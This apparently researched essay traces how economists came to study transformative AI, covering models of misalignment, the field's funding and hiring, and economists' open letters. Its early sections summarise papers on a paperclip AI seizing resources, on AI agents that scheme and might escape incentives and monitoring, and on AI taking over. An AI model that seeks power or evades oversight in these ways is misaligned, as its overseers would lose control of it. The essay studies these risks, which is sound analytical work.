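Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm everyone else. They therefore distinguish direct alignment, which is agreement with the operator's goals, from social alignment, which is agreement with society's goals. Suppose the operator of a social network uses AI to keep people on the site, and the system makes politics more polarized. If the operator is dismayed by this, he gave the AI too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he knows about the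 polarization and carries on, direct alignment has succeeded but social alignment has failed.

The second case is an externality, a cost that falls on people who did not agree to it. Better engineering cannot fix it, because the operator does not want to prevent the harm. Korinek and Balwit propose the usual remedies, such as taxes, bans and impact assessments, along with rules that apply to the AI systems themselves. For example, an enforceable rule against biased lending software would limit how an unethical bank could use such software.

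Society's goals are hard to define because no voting method can always turn people's conflicting preferences into a consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose that AI systems respect only preferences that almost everyone shares, such as avoiding human extinction. They do not estimate how likely extinction is. People often confuse the claim that developers can control their AI with the claim that the result will be good for the public, and Korinek and Balwit's distinction is mainly useful for keeping the two separate.

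### Would a paperclip AI stop itself?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example of misalignment is a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up all the world's resources to do so. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) models this as a "jungle economy", in which the strong take what the weak have. In this economy, an AI that is stronger than every person and always has a use for more resources takes everything.

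The AI starts with no power and keeps acquiring it as long as what it can seize is worth more than what it gives up to become strong enough to seize it. Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on another AI that specializes in the task. To become powerful, the paperclip AI would have to create an AI whose goal is power. That AI would be stronger than its creator and would take the creator's resources too, leaving nothing for paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this and doesn't create it, so it has to trade for its metal.

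The argument depends almost entirely on that assumption. If an AI can make itself more capable while keeping its goals, or solve the alignment problem for its successors, it has no reason to hold back. Gans says the danger returns if a single AI improves itself in this way. People could also build a power-seeking AI directly, for example to defeat a rival. The model gives conditions for a catastrophe instead of a probability, and Gans presents it as grounds for some reassurance but not complacency.

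*The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a market that would stop the paperclip AI. As paperclips crowd out everything else, other participants become willing to give up more to stop production than the AI gains by continuing, so the market's rule, which selects the more valuable action, halts production. But someone would have to make the AI obey the market, because an AI that could take resources would have no reason to obey.

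### Agents more capable than their principals

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the one who does it the agent. The agent may have different goals and know things the principal does not. To keep the agent honest, the principal often has to pay more than the agent could earn elsewhere. This extra income is called an agency rent.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which automated companies and police forces gradually begin to seek influence for themselves, until people lose control. Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this scenario does not fit the large economic literature on agency failures, which are usually modest. An owner may overpay a manager, but the manager seldom takes over the owner's whole life.

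Stuart Armstrong objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that human agents behave well largely because institutions or rivals would punish them. For example, suppose an employee can steal $10,000 but would lose the job if caught. The employee stays honest if the job's extra pay, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is at least $10,000. That requires $20,000 of extra pay if the chance is 50%, and $1 million if it is 1%. If the employer can never detect the theft, no amount is enough. An AI far more capable than its owner might be just as hard to catch.

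*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, 2020) finds that this research gives little support to either side of the debate over AI risk. Economists rarely model agents who are more intelligent than their principals, and small changes in assumptions often change the results. Agency rents are also too narrow a measure of the risk, because delegation is only part of most stories about AI catastrophe. The lack of studies showing that smarter agents are more dangerous is therefore weak evidence that they are safe. Carlier and Davidson still think new models could be useful, since AI systems might accumulate wealth and influence through agency rents.

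Researchers now apply principal-agent theory to existing AI systems. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) combines it with the law that governs human agents, such as brokers and employees. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that economists already have concepts for what safety researchers call scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own goals. Those concepts are most useful while people can still inspect, retrain or replace the agent. The standard remedies require rewards or penalties that the agent cares about and the principal can enforce, and a much more capable AI might be able to escape them.

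## How did the economics of transformative AI become an academic field?

Economists who modeled very advanced AI once worked mostly on their own initiative. Hanson's 2001 paper remained a working paper, and Open Philanthropy's own staff wrote two of the best-known studies of explosive growth. By 2026 the subject was called "the economics of transformative AI" and had a research agenda, a conference volume and a university initiative. AI companies had also hired several of its leading researchers.

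### Where the subject stood in 2019

The NBER, which publishes much of American academic economics, held its first conference on the economics of AI in 2017. The book that followed, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019), has 24 chapters on subjects such as productivity, jobs, privacy, trade, liability law and economists' own use of machine learning. The book focuses on ordinary AI. No chapter title mentions general intelligence, which the publisher describes as "still-hypothetical". The clearest exceptions are Aghion and colleagues' chapter, which covers full automation, and Korinek and Stiglitz's chapter on machines that replace workers.

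The psychologist Daniel Kahneman went further in his comment on a chapter about behavioral economics. He saw no "magic" in the human brain and expected computers to be able to do nearly everything people can. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek quote him at length in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, which opens the 2026 successor to the 2019 book, but they describe the earlier book as mainly about narrow AI, which excels at specific tasks.

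### From an online course to a conference

Korinek studied financial crises until 2015, when he began to move into the economics of AI (Cole, 2026, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*). He joined the University of Virginia three years later and also became economics lead at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). There he made a free course on growth, wages, inequality and how people could control highly intelligent algorithms (GovAI, *'Economics of AI' Open Online Course*). Learners were reviewing it by October 2021, and Coursera's *The Economics of AI* lists 18,410 enrollments but not the number of people who finished.

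The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, paid for the course. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, later recommended a $109,564 grant for Korinek's research, as it announced in *University of Virginia* (2025). In August 2025, according to the Richmond Fed, Korinek launched the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative (EconTAI) at the university. EconTAI runs workshops where faculty and students from all departments work out what rapid progress in AI would mean for their own subjects.

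The field's first large conference had more conventional backers. According to the NBER, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek held the workshop at Stanford on September 18 and 19, 2025, with money from Microsoft and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which funds scientific and economic research. Brynjolfsson opened it by asking the authors to "suspend disbelief" and assume that transformative AI existed. As an example, he used Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's phrase "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of AI systems that match the brightest people in almost every intellectual field and work 10 to 100 times faster.

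That instruction let economists who doubted that AGI was near write about it without defending a forecast, so contributing a chapter is not evidence that an economist expects AGI soon.

### Nine Grand Challenges

In September 2025, the three organizers published a working paper, *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), that lists nine "Grand Challenges" they thought economists should study. Three are standard subjects in economics: growth, innovation and income distribution. The other six are who holds power over decisions, geoeconomics (the use of economic strength to influence other countries), the quality of information, AI safety, people's well-being and how to manage the transition.

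They define transformative AI as AI that raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least three to five times its historical average, according to a summary by the technology writer Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If productivity normally grows by 1% a year, the threshold is 3–5%, far below the 30% growth in output that Davidson calls explosive. The definition makes the subject easier for skeptical economists to accept, but it leaves out some cases that worry AI safety researchers, such as an AI that seizes power without first raising productivity.

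Most of the questions under each heading are also familiar economic ones. Under power, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors ask whether one AI system will dominate or many will compete, and whether big retailers will gain an advantage over small shops. Wladawsky-Berger's list has no question about whether citizens would lose political influence if nobody needed their work. The questions under safety include what alignment costs compared with its benefits, and how markets could reward companies for building safe systems. These are useful questions, and economists are better placed than engineers to answer them. But they treat safety as something a company chooses to supply, and leave out the possibility that no company knows how to build a safe system.

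A second collection followed on December 11, 2025. Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”* (2025) describes 21 essays by economists, technologists and others. The first volume was about AI and American democracy. Contributors to the second volume included Bostrom, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief financial officer and Anthropic's chief of staff, Avital Balwit. Balwit also co-wrote *Aligned with Whom?* with Korinek. Researchers at the think tank RAND used game theory to study a race between the United States and China.

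Wladawsky-Berger reports that the editors asked contributors how society should respond to transformative AI, whereas NBER guidelines do not allow policy recommendations. Five of the 21 essays are by people who also wrote NBER chapters on much the same subjects, so the two collections contain less separate research than their combined length suggests.

### What the 2026 volume covers

*The Economics of Transformative AI* contains sixteen studies, each with a published comment. Sorted by main question, they look like this:

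| Main subject | Chapters | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise, research and measurement | 4 | What slows AI-driven research; what GDP misses |
| Firms, markets and AI agents | 4 | Pricing by an AI monopoly; AI agents that trade for people |
| Work, wages and meaning | 3 | Which workers could adapt; what people are paid after AGI |
| Information and personal choices | 2 | Whether AI discourages original reporting |
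| Public finance | 1 | How to replace taxes on wages |
| Control over decisions | 1 | Whether AI favors central planning |
| Existential risk | 1 | How much to spend on safety |

Two of the sixteen chapters are mainly about power, safety or existential risk. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write about who makes decisions, and Jones writes about safety spending. Athey and Scott Morton's chapter on monopoly is a third, if market power counts. Hadfield and Koh discuss misalignment within a broader chapter on AI agents. Jones takes the probability of catastrophe as given, so no chapter focuses on how likely a catastrophe is or why it might happen.

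Structural risks get better coverage. In a chapter on information, Stiglitz and Màxim Ventura-Bolet argue that if AI passes on information perfectly, people have less reason to produce it. Suppose a newspaper spends $100,000 on an investigation that brings in $150,000 from readers. If half of those readers get the findings free from a chatbot instead, the investigation brings in only $75,000, so the newspaper drops it and the chatbot has no findings to pass on. The public then knows less than before, even though nobody misused the AI and it answered every question correctly.

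Other chapters make the transition look slower or less painful than the workshop's starting assumption suggests. According to Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, companies would at first make little use of a sudden supply of AI geniuses, because managers have designed work to avoid problems that only a genius could solve. Sam Manning and Tomás Aguirre find that many Americans in jobs highly exposed to AI would adapt well to a new job, but that 7.2 million, many in clerical and administrative work, would not.

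Ten of the sixteen chapters have an author who contributed to the 2019 book. The field has grown largely because established economists changed what they assumed about AI. Their involvement quickly gave the field prestige, but it is weaker evidence of lasting growth than a large group of newcomers would be.

### Economists inside AI companies

*UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI’s Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025) reports that Korinek became one of ten members of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council in 2025. By July 2026 he was on leave from the university as Anthropic's head of Transformative AI Economic Studies. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reports that Anthropic also hired Charles Jones from Stanford, and that Google hired Alex Imas from the University of Chicago. Both are on leave from their universities, as is OpenAI's chief economist,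 Aaron Chatterji, from Duke.

By then at least four of the volume's sixteen chapters had an author who worked for or advised a leading AI company (Chatterji, Jones, Korinek and Restrepo). These include both chapters in the final part, on policy, and the only chapter devoted to existential risk. Jones and Korinek presented their chapters before they joined Anthropic's staff, so an employer did not shape the original arguments, but readers will now judge them as the work of company economists.

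Companies also pay economists who stay at universities. According to Google's *AI and economy researchers*, the company offers each scholar in its first group $100,000 in unrestricted funding, plus computing resources and early access to new models. Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* says the company's calls for research proposals have drawn more than 800 responses. Anthropic's *Economics* says the company also funds outside research.

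Some economists work with organizations that study AI's dangers. Cunningham now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and helped Korinek, Brynjolfsson and Agrawal organize the 2026 statement "We Must Act Now", according to Buie-Moltz (2026), in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*. Korinek has written a paper with Davidson and two others on whether automating AI research would be enough to cause a growth explosion.

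In December 2025 Korinek lectured at a workshop run by researchers who study gradual disempowerment. He said an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines" could function without people, though he did not think anyone wanted one. He divided the subject into the good (growth), the bad (lost wages and inequality) and the ugly (AI risk and alignment), and said he unfortunately didn't have much to say about the last. He did describe AI risk as an externality, because a handful of executives were weighing AI's benefits against the risk of disaster for all of humanity, and they would keep much of the gain if they succeeded, while everyone would suffer the harm if they failed.

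### Data and conflicts of interest

Economists who join AI companies get data and computing power that universities can't match. They may also be able to influence the technology. *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, said at Harvard that his team wants to find out whether the company can steer its AI toward helping workers instead of replacing them. He didn't know whether this was possible, but his team could try it, while an economist outside the company could only recommend it.

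The data may be less useful than they sound. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that usage data cannot show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker. Chat logs might show that a call-center employee drafts replies with ChatGPT, but they wouldn't record a company's decision to close the call center. To study hiring and wages, economists need records from employers. Brynjolfsson's study of young workers, for example, used data from a payroll company.

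The most direct allegation of censorship comes from Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI companies. He told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new employers would not let them publish. He did not name the companies, so nobody can check the claim. Stephen Casper of Harvard described a subtler problem, in which researchers who hope to work for Anthropic may avoid certain questions while they are still independent.

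Anthropic's economists have published results that are not obviously good for business. *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie* (Tabarrok 2026) discusses a paper by a group including Korinek and Jones. In that paper's most extreme scenario, US output in 2030 is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI, while the labor share falls from 60% to 45.2%. Workers' total income is about the same as it would be without AI, since 0.452 × 1.324 is roughly 0.60, and all the extra output goes to owners of capital. Publishing this scenario is evidence that the company doesn't release only good news about work. It doesn't show that the economists are free of commercial pressure, because a forecast of enormous growth also helps a company that has to justify its stock price.

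The field's founders had business ties before the recent hiring. In disclosures published by the NBER, Agrawal reports consulting and speaking fees, shares in several technology companies, paid work for a program that helps startups, and seats on the boards of Genpact and Sanctuary. Brynjolfsson reports that industry partly funds his Stanford lab and that he has given more than 400 talks, some of them paid. Readers can learn from such disclosures who pays an economist, but not whether a company blocked a paper or which questions nobody asked, the problems Carson and Casper describe.

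### How established is the field?

Most of the visible jobs are temporary posts at companies, held by professors who can return to their universities. The number of economics departments that have created permanent positions in the subject would be a better measure, but nobody appears to have counted them.

The field has no leading journal of its own. The research agenda eventually appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, though its authors had classified the working paper under growth, technological change and the role of economists. Good economics journals have published work on AI catastrophe, but one economist working on the subject says such work is very hard to publish.

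The subject is taught in a few scattered courses. Besides Korinek's online course, economists can take *Economics of Transformative AI*, a nine-week course from BlueDot Impact, an organization that teaches AI safety. Korinek last taught his Virginia course on AI and the future of work in spring 2024, according to his page on theCourseForum, a student review site. Autor covers AI in a graduate class at MIT. These examples don't show what share of economics students take such a course.

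Europe has the beginnings of a similar network. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who wrote *The Economics of p(doom)*, thank participants in the first workshop of a European research network on AI, held in Paris in December 2024. Poland's National Science Centre, a public agency, funded their work through a grant titled "Will Artificial General Intelligence Bring Extinction or Cornucopia?"

Doctoral students would be the best evidence that the field will last, because they stake their careers on it. There is no public data on how many are writing dissertations on transformative AI or what jobs they find afterwards. One skeptic in the AI safety community thinks it is too late to build the field by training doctoral students, and would rather fund projects that combine economics with other disciplines. An American doctorate in economics usually takes five or six years, so a student who started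 in 2026 would finish in 2031 or 2032. In 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted that AI with all human cognitive abilities was probably three to five years away, which would be before that student graduated.

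## Did economists change which AI risks receive attention?

Economists influenced the wider debate over AI risk if they identified a danger that others had missed, made a known danger a higher priority, shifted funding toward it, or prompted rules about it. Their field could grow without having any of these effects. For each effect, timing matters because economists who repeated other people's warnings may have changed nothing.

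Economists have a mixed record of identifying new AI risks. Dafoe was already warning about economic harms in 2018, though he drew partly on economists, as Kulveit and colleagues did later in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economists supplied much of the theory behind this already recognized risk and worked out consequences that few people would reach by intuition, such as wages that rise until shortly before full automation and then collapse.

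### "We Must Act Now"

Economists made their most public attempt to move AI up the agenda on July 13, 2026, when Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham released a four-sentence statement called "We Must Act Now". It forecasts that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and compares the possible result to the Industrial Revolution, but on a much shorter timescale. It gives one example of a risk, large-scale job displacement, and one of a benefit, higher living standards. The signatories call on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the subject and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI toward complementing people.

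The organizers' press release, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), reported more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. A Reuters story from early that morning, BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI’s economic impact* (2026), gave the number of laureates as 15. Two days later the total number of signatories was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

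Several signatories work for leading AI companies. They include OpenAI chief financial officer Sarah Friar, Google chief scientist Jeff Dean, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and members of Anthropic's economics team. Silicon Canals pointed out that they signed as individuals, so the statement doesn't oblige any company to disclose how its products affect jobs, pay for retraining, or delay a release.

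Job loss is the only one of the main economic worries about AI that appears in the text. The signatories don't mention monopoly, the concentration of wealth or the political power of citizens whose work nobody needs. Agrawal warned in the press release that AI might severely concentrate wealth, and Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, raised the political worry separately. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) quotes him as wanting "collective, democratic choices" because market forces might leave most citizens behind.

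### The extinction statement of 2023

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had used the same method in May 2023 with its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence. Its signatories said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war.

That sentence mentions one harm, human extinction, and no benefits. It doesn't specify a cause, such as misaligned AI or misuse. It is also less demanding than the 2026 statement, since treating something as a priority could mean almost any action by almost anyone. The economists at least say who should steer the technology and in which direction. Neither group asked for a pause in AI development.

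Brynjolfsson and Bengio signed both statements. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists economists among the disciplines represented in the first, on extinction, so Brynjolfsson was not the only economist to sign it. Some economists therefore warned about extinction three years before they organized a warning about jobs.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of extinction fears, was missing from the 2023 list, as The Decoder noted at the time, but appears on the 2026 one. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed in 2023, while the best-known company signatories in 2026 held less senior posts.

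The economists' statement does not mention loss of control, so a legislator who read only that statement would learn nothing about AI that pursues its own goals. The omission is not evidence that they dismiss this risk. They wrote that AI could bring risks "including" job displacement, which allows for others.

### Why some people refused to sign

Critics mostly objected that the statement was vague and that it was too early to act. Noah Smith, who had argued that comparative advantage could protect human jobs, explained why he refused to sign in Noahpinion's *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*. He expected the organizers to publish specific proposals later and thought the public would assume that everyone who had signed the first statement supported those proposals.

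The only policy idea Smith could find was steering AI toward complementing workers, which he thinks nobody knows how to do. James Watt could not have predicted most uses of the steam engine. Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to replace radiologists within a few years, but hospitals hired more of them and paid them better. Smith inferred that the passage on steering came from Acemoglu, who said he had helped revise the text before agreeing to sign it. The passage could just as well have come from Brynjolfsson, who made the same argument in *The Turing Trap*.

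Smith's objection is strong against a panel of experts that picks which AI research to encourage, but weak against measures that work whichever jobs AI affects. Platformer's *The loudest warning about AI and jobs yet* lists several such measures, including reformed unemployment insurance, help with moving costs, and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone loses a job and has to take a worse-paid one. Brynjolfsson's own priority was better data.

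Andrew McAfee, who has written about technology with Brynjolfsson for 15 years, also declined to sign. In *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter*, he objected that the letter mentions job losses before benefits and calls for new institutions before anyone knows whether existing ones will be enough. In his rewritten version, AI "will bring major gains in living standards", and leaders should build the ability to respond quickly to whatever problems appear. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution was harsher; according to Axios, he was glad that no policymaker had tried to steer the steam engine, and he blamed the people who steered nuclear power for destroying it.

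None of these critics complained that the economists had overlooked misalignment. Smith came closest when he wrote that AI is a very severe security threat that governments must act on, whereas doing nothing might be best for the economy.

### Inside or outside the definition of risk

Official documents are a better test of influence than open letters because someone has to decide what to leave out of them. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chairs for more than 30 governments and international organizations, included a section on labor markets. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the second edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage but keeping job loss.

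The 2025 edition had a section on market concentration, mainly because hospitals, banks and other users that rely on the same few AI systems could all fail at once. The 2026 edition has no such section, although India's technology minister writes in a foreword that the report covers "concentration of power". Its section on human autonomy covers critical thinking, trust in automated advice and emotional dependence on chatbots, not market concentration.

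Economists had access to the report's writers. Acemoglu was a senior adviser, Korinek and David Autor reviewed material informally, and Sam Manning, who studies how displaced workers would adapt, was in the writing group. The group also included Tom Davidson and two of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the contributor list can't show whether it was they or the economists who kept labor markets in the report.

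The term "systemic risk" has different meanings in the report and the European Union's AI Act. Bengio and colleagues use it for risks from the widespread use of AI, which include mass unemployment. The Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign the EU's 2025 code of practice must assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must also look for other risks to society as a whole. A company could decide that job loss is one of these, but it isn't on the compulsory list.

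Companies' safety frameworks are narrower still. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI treats hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage as a severe harm, but tracks only abilities that could help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The losses would count if an OpenAI model helped criminals shut down the banking system, but lost wages would not count if companies used the model to replace a million office workers. Google DeepMind likewise leaves structural risks out of its technical safety work.

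One reason for the omission is practical. Before releasing a model, a company can test whether the model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, and hold it back if it does. No comparable test exists for unemployment, which depends on what thousands of employers do after the release.

| Document | Job loss | Market concentration | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | Inside | Inside | Inside |
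| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Inside | No section | Inside |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Not on the compulsory list | Not on the compulsory list | On the compulsory list |
| OpenAI's safety framework, 2025 | Outside | Outside | Partly inside |
| Google DeepMind's safety paper, 2025 | Outside | Outside | Inside |

Funders of AI safety have paid for economic research since Open Philanthropy's work on growth, but not all of their calls for proposals cover economic harms. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute asked for projects that would limit one such harm, the concentration of power through AI. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, which offered about $40 million, was for technical safety research and did not cover job loss or monopoly.

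Economists had the most influence on documents that inform governments about AI risks, and the least on documents that specify when a company should stop.

### Who warned first?

Economic concerns might have risen without economists, most obviously because the models improved. Acemoglu, who predicted in 2024 that productivity gains would be very small, now says recent advances have made him more worried about near-term disruption, according to *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If better AI changed the mind of the field's best-known skeptic, it probably changed other people's too. In that case, economists were responding to events as well as influencing others.

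Layoffs explain less of the change in attention. Platformer cites a June 2026 report in which the Yale Budget Lab found no connection between AI use and changes in employment. Some evidence points to weaker demand for young workers, but worried economists are often thinking about later models. Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania said in Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* that he didn't think AI had hit the labor market yet, "but I think it's coming". News of layoffs could still frighten the public, whether or not AI caused them, and companies sometimes have reasons to blame AI for cuts they wanted anyway.

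Public opinion is also an incomplete explanation. In a poll that the Center for AI Safety quoted in 2023, 61% of Americans already believed that AI threatened humanity's future. If politicians had followed that fear, they would have had as much reason to focus on extinction as on jobs.

AI companies warned about jobs before most economists did. In spring 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* describes a divide in which people who build AI expect it to destroy millions of jobs and people who study labor markets do not. Such a forecast could help a company persuade investors that its product can do the work of expensive employees. But the heads of the same companies also signed the extinction statement, so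 commercial interest doesn't explain why attention would shift from extinction to job loss.

The timing of AI safety campaigners' statements is the hardest to reconcile with a large role for economists. In an open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models and asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones. In September 2025, more than 200 people called for international limits on AI, citing both mass unemployment and the difficulty of keeping control of AI, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. A month later, more than 800 people signed a "Statement on Superintelligence" that listed the same two dangers, according to Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). They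 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it, according to the Future of Life Institute's page of open letters.

The economists' statement came late as a public warning about jobs, but its organizers added the support of a profession that had mostly been skeptical. Brynjolfsson told The New York Times that there had been "a notable change in the profession". Economists still disagreed about job loss, however. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists a month before the statement, eight expected AI to have no net effect on the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains.

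### A wider agenda or a substitute?

The more favorable reading is that economists widened the discussion of AI risk and made it respectable. The signatures support part of this, since LeCun and Bengio both signed despite disagreeing about extinction, as did Paul Krugman on the left and Tyler Cowen and Niall Ferguson on the right. People who would never attend a conference on superintelligence can now discuss radically more powerful AI without seeming eccentric.

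Yet the signatories made only the economic danger respectable. There is no evidence that anyone who joined out of concern about jobs later took misalignment more seriously. Influence has also run in the other direction, since "transformative AI", a phrase the economists use in their last sentence, came from Open Philanthropy.

There is little sign yet that economists have affected policy. Platformer reports support in both American parties for a sovereign wealth fund that AI companies would pay for, which resembles the public ownership that some economists favor. But economists were not the only people advocating the idea, and it has not become law.

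The less favorable reading is that job loss has displaced misalignment as a focus of attention. In 2023 some people made the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction distracted from harms AI was already causing. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, replied that governments and companies had to deal with both. His organization seems to have taken a similar view of the economists' letter. Its newsletter *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026) described the letter as a call for action on "potential near-term economic disruption", alongside news about new models and a scenario for AI's future.

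Whether one danger has displaced another depends on whether one measures share of coverage or number of stories. Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories a year about AI risk, 40 of them about losing control of AI. If interest in jobs then raises the total to 400, of which 80 are about loss of control, the number of stories about loss of control has doubled even though their share has halved. The complaint that loss of control was displaced would be supported only if judged by share.

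Risk documents so far offer little support for the complaint that economic concerns are displacing other AI risks. The 2026 edition of Bengio's report devotes eight pages to loss of control and five to labor markets. The EU code requires companies to assess loss of control but not labor market effects. The only evidence for the complaint is the wording of the economists' statement and the press coverage that followed, most of which was about jobs and whether governments should steer technology.

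Economic risks could still draw attention away from other AI risks later, because the remedies overlap so little. Wage insurance and better employment statistics would help displaced workers but would not stop an AI system that ignored its instructions. A government that adopted both might wrongly believe it had dealt with AI risk.
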